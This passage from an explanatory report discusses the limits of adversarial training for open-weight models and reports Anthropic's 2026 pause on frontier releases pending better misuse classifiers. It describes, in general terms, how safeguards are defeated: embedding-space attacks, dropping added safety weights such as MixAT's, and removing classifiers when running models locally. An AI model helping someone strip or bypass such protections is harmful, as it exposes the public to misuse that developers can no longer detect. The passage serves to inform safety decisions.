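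An attacker may not need to retrain the model to get past its protection, since unlimited attacks on the embeddings defeated every model Xhonneux and colleagues trained. With a method like MixAT, which stores the protection in a small set of added weights, anyone who has the original model can leave those weights out.

A person who runs the model on their own computer can also remove the safety classifier, and the developer has no account to ban and no log in which to notice an attack. The maintenance cycle also fails, because the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies that people already have.

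Adversarial training is still worthwhile for an operator that hosts an open-weight model. If the bank runs one on its own servers, customers can only send it messages, so they face the same obstacles as with a private model. But before publishing the weights, the developer should judge the danger by what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Anthropic had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the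 passage.

The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next generation of models, and some news reports treated this delay and the release pause as one decision. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the training delay is meant to give the company time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted it. The release pause has no fixed length because it depends on the classifiers.

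Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and less than six months earlier it had launched Fable 5 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Even so, it would not release more capable models protected only by their own refusals and the existing classifiers. A more capable model can do more damage each time an attack succeeds, so a failure rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for the next. Johnson does not report what standard the classifiers have to meet or how far short of it they fell.
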